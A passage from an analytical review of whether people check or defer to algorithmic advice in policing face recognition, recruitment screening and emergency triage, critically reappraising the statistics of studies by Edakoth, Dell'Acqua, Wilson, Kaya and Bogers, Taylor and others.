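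Half of the retired officers wrote that they had reasoned for themselves before looking at the AI's recommendation. Among the other participants, 12 said that they accepted the AI's answer when an explanation was hard to follow, because checking the answer was too much effort. One would expect this when checking takes a lot of effort, and here the explanation itself added to that effort.

### Can people spot a false face match?

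Face recognition gives an officer something more definite to check. The software turns each photograph into a set of numbers, scores how similar two sets are, and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. A person can then compare the two faces.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how well people detect an algorithm's false matches. They showed 12 pairs of photographs to each of 801 untrained volunteers. Some pairs were genuine matches, and the rest showed different people whom commercial algorithms had scored as matches. The false matches came from three security settings, which differ in how often the algorithm mistakes two different people for the same person.

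| Security setting | Algorithm's false match rate | False matches people accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Medium | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Higher | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

(The 10% is calculated from d′ and c.) People caught 91.5% of the false matches at the lower setting and 79% at the higher one, so the share they missed more than doubled. Edakoth and colleagues misdescribe this in their discussion as detection falling by more than half.

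People did worse at the higher setting because the stricter threshold had already removed the easy cases. A loose threshold may match two men because both are bald and bearded, and a reviewer will quickly see that their noses differ. A strict threshold rejects that pair and lets through only people who look almost identical, so the reviewer has to find a difference that the algorithm missed.

A strict threshold is still much safer overall. Suppose an algorithm compares a million pairs of photographs of different people. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, it produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who accept 8.5% of them let through 85. At 1 in 100,000, it produces ten, and reviewers who accept 21% let through about two. But a police force can't assume that reviewers will catch the same share of mistakes after it tightens the threshold.

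The criterion, c, also fell, which Edakoth and colleagues interpret as people becoming less inclined to answer "different people". But the pairs appeared in random order and nobody knew which setting each pair came from, so people can't have adjusted their caution to the setting. A higher false alarm rate lowers c even if people's standards stay the same.

People accepted only 67% of the genuine matches, so human review would have discarded a third of the algorithm's correct results. The researchers had picked genuine pairs with relatively low similarity scores and, within each setting, the highest-scoring false matches, so typical pairs of both kinds may be easier to judge. But police images are often worse than the clear, front-facing photographs in this study. People's ability to tell genuine matches from false ones also depended on the algorithm, with d′ ranging from 1.06 to 1.44 at the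 higher setting across four algorithms of similar accuracy.

Edakoth and colleagues never told the volunteers what the algorithm had decided, because they wanted to measure how well people could compare faces without its influence. The study therefore shows whether people can catch false matches, but not whether an officer who knows the algorithm has found a match would defer to it.

### When people see the algorithm's verdict

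In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 members of the public looked at 78 pairs of faces for two to ten seconds each and said whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw a simulated face-recognition system's answer and could change their own. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

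Seeing the verdicts raised people's accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. Anyone who had accepted every verdict would have scored 92.3%, so overall people relied on the system too little. But on the six pairs the system got wrong, the verdict made people less accurate, because some switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of what people did when they disagreed with the system. They switched to its answer about half the time when it was right and about 40% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of only about 0.2. Their own confidence made much more difference. People who had called their first answer a guess switched on 30% of the pairs that the system got right and 33% of those it got wrong. For people who had been definite, the figure was 6.7% in both cases. (These percentages include pairs on which the person and the system agreed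 from the start.)

People seem to have switched to the AI's verdict when they felt unsure of their own answers, without being able to tell when it was wrong. But they had little chance to do anything else, because the photographs were gone before the verdict appeared. An officer can usually look again, and an experiment that left the faces on the screen might find more deliberation.

Earlier experiments also found that people lean towards an algorithm's verdict. Hua and colleagues describe one in which people followed a fictitious algorithm's labels even though the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* summarises another, in which Howard and colleagues found that people judged two faces to be more similar when an algorithm had declared them the same person.

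The influence may have little to do with the verdict coming from a machine. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants also tended to side with the verdict of a fictional "super-recogniser", a person exceptionally good at recognising faces. Participants who were themselves good at recognising faces were no less influenced than the rest.

### Choosing from a list of candidates

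When police search a database for an unknown suspect, facial recognition software often returns several candidates, sometimes with a confidence score for each. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 members of the public the results of two simulated searches. Each included a photograph of a real suspect and three candidates, all presumably innocent.

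In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the candidate with 98 as looking most like the suspect, at 4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.20 for the candidate with 84. But when they had to identify the suspect, the scores made no difference, and they chose each candidate about a third of the time.

In the other search, Stewart and Kukucka replaced the scores with random biographical details. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had served in the military, and one had been in prison when the crime took place, so he could not have committed it. Of the 84 people who identified someone, 51.2% chose the man with the convictions and 26.2% chose the man who had been in prison.

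The experiment can't establish that a criminal record influences people more than a number does. All the faces in the first search were white and all those in the second were Black, while most participants were white, and people find it harder to identify faces of another race. Many participants were also inattentive. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had seen, so some of those who chose the prisoner may not have noticed the dates.

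There is older evidence that professionals are also influenced in this way. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 experiment in which Dror and colleagues took lists of possible matches from a fingerprint database and shuffled them before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. The order of the list influenced their conclusions even though they were looking closely at the evidence.

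Many police users of face recognition have less training than those examiners. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used the technology had completed formal training in it. But they also cite research suggesting that the benefits of training are small and inconsistent.

### Doubts that don't change decisions

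*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) compared professionals' opinions of algorithms with their use of them. The study surveyed 1,019 Americans in late 2022. About 29% had worked in law enforcement, and most of the rest had worked in law. Respondents imagined being a judge while investigators requested a warrant to search a robbery suspect's home. The investigators' source had identified the suspect with 75% confidence. Respondents were randomly told that this source was an anonymous informant who had seen footage of the crime on television, an eyewitness who had looked through mugshots, or a face-recognition program.

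Support for the warrant was about five percentage points higher with the program than with the informant, and about the same as with the eyewitness. Kennedy and colleagues found no significant difference between professions. Some respondents wrote that face recognition doesn't lie. Others worried that it could be racially biased or wanted more evidence, but said they would probably issue the warrant anyway.

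In another part of the survey, respondents predicted whether defendants would reoffend and could revise their predictions after receiving advice. They gave slightly more weight to an algorithm's advice than to an experienced judge's, but 79% gave the advice they received a weight below 0.5. One respondent wrote that algorithms aren't very reliable for human behaviour and then adopted all of the algorithm's predictions.

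These professionals did not show algorithm aversion, but the survey is weak evidence of deference. In the warrant scenario, every source had the same level of confidence and respondents had no photographs to compare, so they could only decide how much to trust each kind of source. The inconsistency between their comments and their choices is more informative, because an officer who expresses doubts about an algorithm in an interview may still act on its next match.

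### From a match to an arrest

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites research by Fussey and Murray (2020) on police use of live face recognition in London, where cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. Police judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Even if police accepted every match, at most a third can have been correct. The officers may well have rejected many false matches, but they also accepted many.

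The same paper describes the first known arrest in the United States due to faulty face recognition. It states that Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a clearly incorrect match. If so, nobody had weighed the match against other evidence, and even a careful second look at the photographs would have been a limited safeguard.

This is because of how a database search works. Suppose police compare a suspect's photograph with ten million others, using an algorithm that wrongly matches one pair in a million. On average, the search will return ten innocent people, whether or not the offender is in the database. All of them will resemble the offender, since that is how the algorithm picked them. An officer who compares the faces again, or shows a candidate's photograph to a witness, is partly repeating the algorithm's test. Phone records or an alibi are better checks because the algorithm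 did not use them to pick the candidates. But such evidence helps only if people use it, and some of Stewart and Kukucka's participants identified a man even though his prison record ruled him out.

In a more recent review of the system's false matches, London's Metropolitan Police found that only people on wanted lists had been arrested. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) cites this review but adds that recent events have put its finding in question.

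Police also use tools that predict whether a person will commit or suffer a crime. In England, Durham Constabulary used one called HART to help with decisions about bail. Jorgensen and colleagues cite interviews from 2024 in which 40 Police Scotland practitioners were averse to predictive risk assessment and face recognition. At their own workshop, where half of the 30 participants were police, all four groups that rated risk assessment of individuals called it an unacceptable use of AI. Given Kennedy and colleagues' results, though, these opinions are a poor guide to what officers do with a risk score.

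Officers' choices also depend on how much freedom they have. Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021) compared predictive policing in Amsterdam and Berlin. According to Mehrotra and colleagues' summary, Amsterdam's police had room for professional judgement, while Berlin's worked under more hierarchical control. Selten and colleagues add that the German officers could less easily depart from the system's recommendations. Fewer overrides in Berlin would therefore not necessarily mean that officers there had thought less about the predictions.

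## Do recruiters assess applicants or follow the AI's ranking?

Most recruiters are freer than Berlin's police to depart from their software's recommendations, but they lack time, since one vacancy can bring in hundreds of applications. If the software is usually right, a recruiter may reasonably decide that most applications aren't worth opening.

### When is an application worth reading?

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper from 2022, turns this decision into a model. Each applicant is either good or poor, and a machine gives the recruiter a score, s, between 0 and 1. Good applicants tend to get high scores and poor ones low scores, with these densities:

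$$f(s \mid \text{good}) = a\,s^{a-1} \qquad f(s \mid \text{poor}) = a\,(1-s)^{a-1}$$

The number a is the machine's precision. When a is 1, both densities are flat, so the score carries no information. As a increases, the two groups' scores move apart until a score is almost enough to identify the group it came from.

If a proportion p of applicants are good, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an applicant with score s is one of them:

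$$P(\text{good} \mid s) = \frac{s^{a-1}\,p}{s^{a-1}\,p + (1-s)^{a-1}(1-p)}$$

The recruiter earns 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. She can decide on the score alone or examine the application first, which lowers her payoff by C, a number between 0 and ½. In the model, examining the application always reveals the right decision, so it earns her 1 − C for certain. If she relies on the score, her expected payoff is the probability that the decision it favors is right. She therefore examines an application only when P(good | s) lies between C and 1 − C.

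Suppose that half the applicants are good and C is 0.2. If a is 2, P(good | s) equals s and all scores are equally common. The recruiter reads the 60% of applications that score between 0.2 and 0.8 and judges them perfectly. She decides the other 40% by their scores and gets one in ten of them wrong, so 96% of all her decisions are right. The table gives the results for other levels of precision. Her payoff is her accuracy minus C times the share of applications she reads.

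| Precision, a | Machine's accuracy alone | Decided without reading | Final accuracy | Recruiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 65% | 10% | 98.6% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 75% | 40% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 74% | 96.3% | 0.91 |
| 4 | 94% | 88% | 97.8% | 0.95 |

As the machine improves, final accuracy falls and then recovers. When the machine goes from useless to mediocre, the recruiter stops reading some applications that she would have judged perfectly and relies instead on scores that are wrong 14% of the time (at a = 1.5). By a = 3 she has stopped reading most applications, but the scores she relies on are wrong only 5% of the time, so further improvements in the machine mostly remove mistakes.

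Deferring is still rational for the recruiter, because her payoff rises at every step as the effort she saves outweighs the accuracy she loses. Her employer may disagree if it bears the losses from bad hires while she does the work of reading applications.

The dip depends heavily on the assumption that effort reveals the truth. That assumption is why a useless machine leads to perfect hiring in the model, and why Dell'Acqua can prove that underestimating the machine never makes decisions worse. Suppose instead that reading an application gives the right answer 90% of the time and reduces the recruiter's payoff by 0.1, and that she then goes by her reading alone. She reads the same applications as before, but final accuracy is now 90%, 89.6%, 90.0%, 93.7% and 96.6% for the five levels of precision. The dip shrinks to less than half a percentage point. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that imperfect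 effort would be more realistic and would turn the U-shaped curve into a J. If recruiters judge applications much less accurately than the machine, deferring to it will mostly improve decisions.

### An experiment with 181 recruiters

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters had to click to reveal each part of an application, which let him measure clicks as well as time.

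He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AIs, and told those with an AI how accurate it was: about 75%, about 85%, or more than 99%. The most accurate AI reported the true answers. Recruiters practised with feedback on four applications alone and eight with their AI, then judged 32 without feedback. The averages below cover those 32 applications and the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. They are calculated by adding the paper's regression estimates to the average for recruiters without AI.

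| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Right decisions | Accuracy score (1 to 10) | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

The accuracy score combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, so a very confident right decision scores 10 and a very confident wrong one scores 1.

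Dell'Acqua's main conclusion is that recruiters with the 75% AI were more accurate than those with the 85% AI, but the evidence for this is thin. The two groups' shares of correct decisions differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = .52). Their accuracy scores differed by 0.21 points, with a p-value of .05 or .06 depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis adjusts for.

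The result for time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent over 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, as you would expect if people check less when they think the AI is better. But they made only slightly more clicks, and the difference was not significant, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking about much the same information.

Recruiters with the mediocre AI also spent ten seconds longer than recruiters with no AI, which the model doesn't explain. In the model, people without useful advice read everything, so nobody should work harder than they do. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those without AI, so the better AI didn't clearly reduce effort. It is more accurate to say that the mediocre AI slowed people down, perhaps because they kept having to settle disagreements between its recommendation and their own view.

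#### Which mistakes recruiters caught

We can roughly estimate how many of the AI's mistakes recruiters caught from how often they followed its recommendations and how often their decisions were right. If each AI was as accurate on these 32 applications as Dell'Acqua had told recruiters, those with the 75%-accurate AI followed about 69% of its right recommendations and only 5% of its wrong ones. Those with the 85%-accurate AI followed about 78% of the right ones and 48% of the wrong ones.

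Ten extra seconds could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it. Recruiters without AI got 28% of their decisions wrong, so it would be surprising if a little more care let them catch 95% of an AI's mistakes. The two algorithms probably made mistakes on different applicants, and the weaker one's may have been easier to spot, like the false face matches at Edakoth and colleagues' lower security setting. If so, the better AI would have been harder to correct even for a recruiter paying full attention.

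#### Experienced recruiters

Dell'Acqua also concludes that experienced recruiters drove the benefit of the weaker AI, but the evidence that experience mattered is weak. Compared with no AI, the 75% AI raised the share of right decisions by 3.1 percentage points among the 72% of recruiters who reported considerable experience, and by 0.4 points among the rest. The difference between the groups is smaller than its standard error.

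With the nearly perfect AI, experienced recruiters gained 10.9 points and the others 16.8. Experienced recruiters plausibly trust their own judgement more, which would hurt them when the AI is almost always right. Across both groups, recruiters rejected 15% of this AI's recommendations, even though they knew it was almost never wrong.

### Would the AI do better without the recruiters?

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same table. The good AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, but recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time. He argues that these recruiters deferred to it too little, and that an employer would do better to take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

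He is right about this task. He also corrects Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which he quotes as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In Dell'Acqua's table, the recruiters with high-quality AI did 2.1 percentage points better, though the difference was not significant.

Dell'Acqua's conclusion is harder to extend to ordinary hiring. He told recruiters to judge a single ability for which he had a test score, and the applications contained nothing that the recruiters could use and the AI couldn't. An employer usually wants several qualities, has no test score to check against, and may have information about the job that the software lacks. In that setting, a recruiter adds something only if she departs from the AI in the right cases, and the recruiters with the 85% AI mostly didn't.

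Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, and points out that Dell'Acqua changed the wording as well as the percentage. Dell'Acqua described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Recruiters could have been reacting to these words. They would have learned little about the real difference from practice, because over eight applications the 85% AI would be right 6.8 times on average and the 75% AI 6 times. An experiment that paired each description with each percentage could settle this. If the wording mattered, employers could keep the better AI and describe it less favorably.

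### Following a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) varied which applicants the AI favoured, whereas Dell'Acqua had varied how often it was right. They recruited members of the American public online and gave them four minutes to choose three of five applicants to interview. Of these participants, 528 provided usable data. Four of the applicants were qualified men with equally good work histories, and the fifth was unqualified. Two of the qualified men were White and two belonged to another racial group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), as signalled by their names and club memberships.

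Each person picked three applicants once without AI and then three more times with simulated AI recommendations. One set of recommendations was neutral, one was moderately biased and one was severely biased, recommending both applicants of one race and neither of the other. Because they had to pick three applicants, most people chose either two White men or two men from the other group. The table shows how often they chose a White majority, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

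| AI recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favours White applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favours the other group | 9% | 14% |

People closely followed the AI's recommendations, whichever group it favoured. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, they showed no significant preference for either group, so the bias in their choices came from the recommendations. When the AI was moderately biased, Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between how often people favoured White applicants and how often the AI did.

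This is strong evidence that the AI influenced people's choices, but it doesn't show that they failed to read the applications. The four qualified applicants were equally good, so someone who compared them all carefully might still have let the AI break the tie. The AI never recommended a weaker candidate over a stronger one, so participants had reason to reject its choice only if they noticed its bias.

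Participants had little chance of noticing bias from one list, because a fair system that picked two of four equally qualified applicants at random would still choose the two White men one time in six. A recruiter who fills one job at a time would need to compare lists across many vacancies to see the pattern. But some participants clearly weren't reading much. In 15% of the original trials, they chose the unqualified applicant, whose work history was for a different job. Wilson and colleagues excluded those trials.

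#### Does a bias test beforehand help?

Half of the participants took an implicit association test before choosing applicants, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first could raise the selection of applicants who went against racial stereotypes, such as Black applicants for high-status jobs, by 13%.

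The order of the tasks changed how job status affected people's choices (p = .006), but none of the direct comparisons between the two orders was significant. The result also concerns which group people preferred in general, not how closely they followed the AI. Because the experiment used a five-minute sorting task rather than a full training course, it provides little evidence about whether courses work.

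Having a low opinion of the AI only partly protected people from its influence. When it severely favoured the other group, even people who rated its recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to choose a White majority for high-status jobs than when they had no AI. This analysis was exploratory, and people gave their ratings after they had chosen. But Kennedy and colleagues found something similar among legal professionals, some of whom acted on a face-recognition match they had just criticised.

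### When recruiters can skip the list

Professional recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, behave more independently. For each vacancy, they search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people. In 2023 the company added a system that first shows them 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or ignore. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters skipped the list for 37% of them (21,695).

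Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers measured gender balance by dividing the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means women and men had the same chance of being contacted. Automatically contacting the AI's top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.70. The ratio was 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the list and 0.85 for those who checked it.

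The recruiters who checked the list did not just copy it. The people they contacted from it had a ratio of 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the top of the same lists. When they then searched the database themselves, the ratio rose to 0.88. Kaya and Bogers conclude that more deliberation leads to fairer results and that recruiters and AI together do better than either alone.

The figures support the claim that recruiters exercised some judgement, but they are weaker evidence about its cause. Recruiters chose when to check the list, often based on the job's difficulty or industry, so the two sets of vacancies may have differed from the start. Kaya and Bogers also infer deliberation rather than measure it directly, based on a rise in the ratio from the CVs recruiters viewed to those they clicked on and then those they chose. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from recruiters, so it isn't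 obvious what they could have considered that led them to choose more women.

The ratio also compares contacted candidates with everyone in the database rather than with the people qualified for each job. If many vacancies are for electricians and most electricians are men, the ratio can fall below 1 even if recruiters treat every qualified person equally. So a change in the ratio can't show whether recruiters found better candidates.

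### How much control do recruiters think they have?

Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 people in the United States who used generative AI in hiring (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026). Most felt that they made the decisions and that AI handled minor tasks, but their descriptions of their work often suggested otherwise. One used AI to screen applicants and said she didn't need to double-check whom it had filtered out. Another used an AI agent that approved 15% of applicants, and she moved them to the next stage "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible for the outcome and the bot only followed her instructions.

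She may be right that she is responsible, but that doesn't mean she weighed the applications. She can tell the bot what to look for, but she would have to open some files to find out whether it judged a particular applicant correctly.

Recruiters also used AI earlier in the process, to write job descriptions, interview questions and the rubrics for scoring answers. Surati and colleagues therefore call AI an "invisible architect". If an AI-written rubric gives no credit for experience outside the industry, a recruiter can read every application carefully and still reject a strong career-changer. Some recruiters passed AI summaries of interviews to the hiring manager, and one said that people very rarely went back to the transcripts. A manager who deliberates over such a summary is weighing evidence that the AI selected.

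Several recruiters, however, had become suspicious of applications that matched the job description too neatly, because they assumed the applicants had used AI to write them. They relied instead on gut feeling and on whether someone would fit the company's culture, which Surati and colleagues fear could introduce other biases. These recruiters were judging independently of the AI, but not necessarily deliberating.

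The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Surati and colleagues messaged 560 people who used generative AI in hiring. Of these, 19 took part, and three more people joined through other contacts. The researchers also relied on recruiters' accounts of their work and did not observe it. But people tend to present themselves as careful, so a recruiter who volunteers that she doesn't check is probably telling the truth.

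### The applicants nobody reads

A ranking influences hiring even if the recruiter examines every application she opens. Suppose that ten of 200 applicants are strong and the software places six of them in its top 20. If she reads only those 20, the chance that she finds a given strong applicant is

$$P(\text{found}) = P(\text{in the top 20}) \times P(\text{recognised once read})$$

If she recognises 70% of the strong applicants she reads, she finds 4.2 of the ten on average, and with perfect judgment she would find six. She can't find the other four because the ranking put them too low for her to read. Missing them is an omission error, which is harder to catch than a bad recommendation because there is nothing on the screen to question.

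Software is only one reason recruiters don't see some candidates. Jobindex's recruiters view about 106 CVs per vacancy, fewer than one in 1,700 of those in the database, but they didn't read the whole database before the company introduced recommendations either. Keyword searches also hide people, but a recruiter knows at least roughly whom her keywords leave out, and she can change them. With a ranking, she usually can't tell why someone came 140th.

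How much the ranking matters depends on how many people apply. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform that two of the authors are affiliated with. There, an AI interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and gives recruiters a report with a score and skill ratings.

In one experiment, each recruiter had at most 266 candidates, few enough to consider each in detail. All the candidates had completed the AI interview, and the researchers randomly varied whether recruiters saw the reports. Hiring managers, who didn't know which recruiter had picked whom, later passed 46% of the candidates chosen with reports and 29% of those chosen without them.

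In the other experiment, 34,493 people applied for a single junior engineering job. Spending one minute on each application would have taken 575 hours, so recruiters had to use shortcuts. Recruiters with AI reports could focus on applicants who had completed the interview and scored above the platform's threshold, while recruiters without reports could use an automated résumé score. About three-quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it, which in practice took most of them out of consideration. Candidates shortlisted with reports again passed the final interview more often. The difference was 20 percentage points, but the standard error was 11.8, so the true difference could be close to zero.

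These results are a good argument for using the reports. Recruiters rarely opened the interview video or transcript, so they mostly took the AI's ratings on trust, yet their shortlists still seem to have improved. Résumés are a poor alternative. About a fifth of the applicants who completed the interview in the larger experiment claimed a required skill in which the AI found no ability, and a human expert who scored 60 of the recorded interviews agreed with 96.1% of the AI's judgements about whether people had a skill.

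But pass rates cover only the people recruiters shortlisted, so they don't measure how many good applicants refused to talk to an AI or fell just below the threshold. Aka and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Avery and colleagues in which requiring an AI-evaluated interview deterred the most qualified applicants and women in particular.

Employers may never learn about such losses. Jobindex trained its recommender on the responses of candidates whom recruiters had contacted, so the training data included no responses from people who were never contacted. To find out whom a ranking misses, a recruiter would have to read some low-ranked applications chosen at random. In the example with 200 applicants, four of the 180 below the cut-off are strong, and a random sample of 20 from those 180 would include at least one strong applicant only 38% of the time. The recruiter would need to repeat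 this over many vacancies before concluding that the ranking missed nobody.

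## Do clinicians check AI advice in triage and diagnosis?

Hospitals can see whether patients recover, deteriorate or come back, so they get more evidence of their mistakes than employers, who may never learn whom their software overlooked. But that evidence often reaches someone other than the clinician who made the decision. This is a particular problem in triage, where a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs care and then moves on to the next patient.

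### Ranking patients in a few minutes

The most common triage scale in the United States is the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1, for patients who need treatment immediately, to level 5, for cases that aren't urgent. According to ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023), nurses choose the level within minutes of a patient's arrival, and vital signs such as pulse are the only objective data the scale uses. Staff see patients at levels 1 and 2 quickly and often send those at levels 4 and 5 to a separate fast track. Patients at level 3 tend to wait longest. In China, triage nurses have three to five minutes to combine a patient's complaint, vital signs and history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (2026).

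Triage nurses make many mistakes without AI. ACEP Now describes a study of 5.3 million American emergency visits in which one patient in three was given the wrong triage level. Only 66% of the patients who needed life-stabilising treatment were given level 1 or 2. *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* (2015) tested 69 Swiss nurses on written cases. They rated 59.6% of the cases correctly, 26.8% as less urgent than they were and 13.6% as more urgent. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* (2026) reports that published error rates range from 14.5% to 33%. An AI could therefore help without being especially accurate, and a nurse who overrides it may well be wrong.

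Some AI software recommends a triage level. Other software reorders the scans waiting for a radiologist, for example by putting suspected brain bleeds first. If it misses a bleed, the radiologist has no reason to open that scan early. Doctors also ask chatbots for possible diagnoses.

### What nurses do with an AI triage score

Very few published studies examine nurses using AI triage scores with real patients. A June 2025 review, *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, found only six studies of the effects of AI triage in practice, covering tools as different as voice recognition and risk prediction. Another 2025 review, *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, lists the lack of empirical trials among its limitations.

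In the most informative study, Taylor and colleagues compared the six months before and after three emergency departments in the northeastern United States each introduced an AI triage tool. The tool uses an older kind of machine learning rather than a language model. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The tool estimates the patient's risk of needing intensive care, emergency surgery or a hospital bed, and converts these risks into a recommended triage level. The nurse sees the recommendation and a written explanation within seconds, and can choose a different level. Levin and several coauthors helped develop the tool.

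| Level the nurse assigned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (most urgent) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 (least urgent) | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Total visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

(The percentages for levels 1 and 2 are calculated from the other counts.) Nurses moved patients mainly from level 3 to levels 4 and 5. If the mix of patients stayed the same, at least 11% got a different level than they would have before. The number of patients at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed, from 22,769 to 22,721, but their share fell because more people came.

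The median visit became 19 minutes shorter, and Levin and colleagues attribute about 16 of those minutes to the tool. Nurses also got better at identifying patients who would later die in hospital or need intensive care, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a press report on the study. But other changes in the departments over the year could have contributed to these results, and Taylor and colleagues didn't establish whether patients ended up healthier.

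Before-and-after counts can't show how often nurses overrode the AI, or whether they moved patients up or down when they did. But Taylor and colleagues also asked nurses to mark whether they agreed with each recommendation. Nurses who agreed often generally performed better than the AI alone, while those who agreed less often always performed worse than it. Accepting every recommendation would have only matched the AI's performance, so the nurses who beat it must have correctly overridden it in some cases. Taylor and colleagues caution that these nurses may have been better clinicians who could tell when to follow the AI.

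Other recent studies that mention triage don't fill this gap. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (2026) surveyed nurses in nine Shanghai emergency departments where nurses work with AI-recommended triage levels. It examined whether they intended to use the system, not how often they overrode it.

Nover and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses to predict whether each patient would be admitted to hospital. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and a machine-learning model 85.4%, and combining their predictions was no more accurate than using the model alone, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. DHInsights, a health-technology publication, points out that the model's predictions never reached the staff making decisions.

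In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026), nurses chose the same triage level as a physician for 53.1% of children, compared with 76.1% for ChatGPT 4o and 47.0% for Grok 3. The nurses didn't see either chatbot's answers. Copying ChatGPT's would have made them more accurate, and copying Grok's less accurate.

Some headlines also described a study of diagnosis as a study of triage. In April 2026, Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* reported that an AI had outperformed two experienced physicians at diagnosing patients from the records available at several points in real emergency visits, beginning with triage. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, youcanknowthings objects that the two weren't emergency doctors, and that listing likely diagnoses from a chart isn't really what emergency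 doctors do. No one in the comparison had to decide whether to accept the AI's advice.

### Planting errors in the advice

Experiments on diagnosis and treatment test more directly whether clinicians catch an AI's mistakes, because researchers can deliberately add mistakes to its advice. But the clinicians in these experiments aren't deciding which patients to treat first, so the results may not apply to triage.

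The best-known of these is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, then made 12 of the next 40 incorrect.

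| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect is very large, but the table compares right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with no suggestion. The gap therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with any help from right advice.

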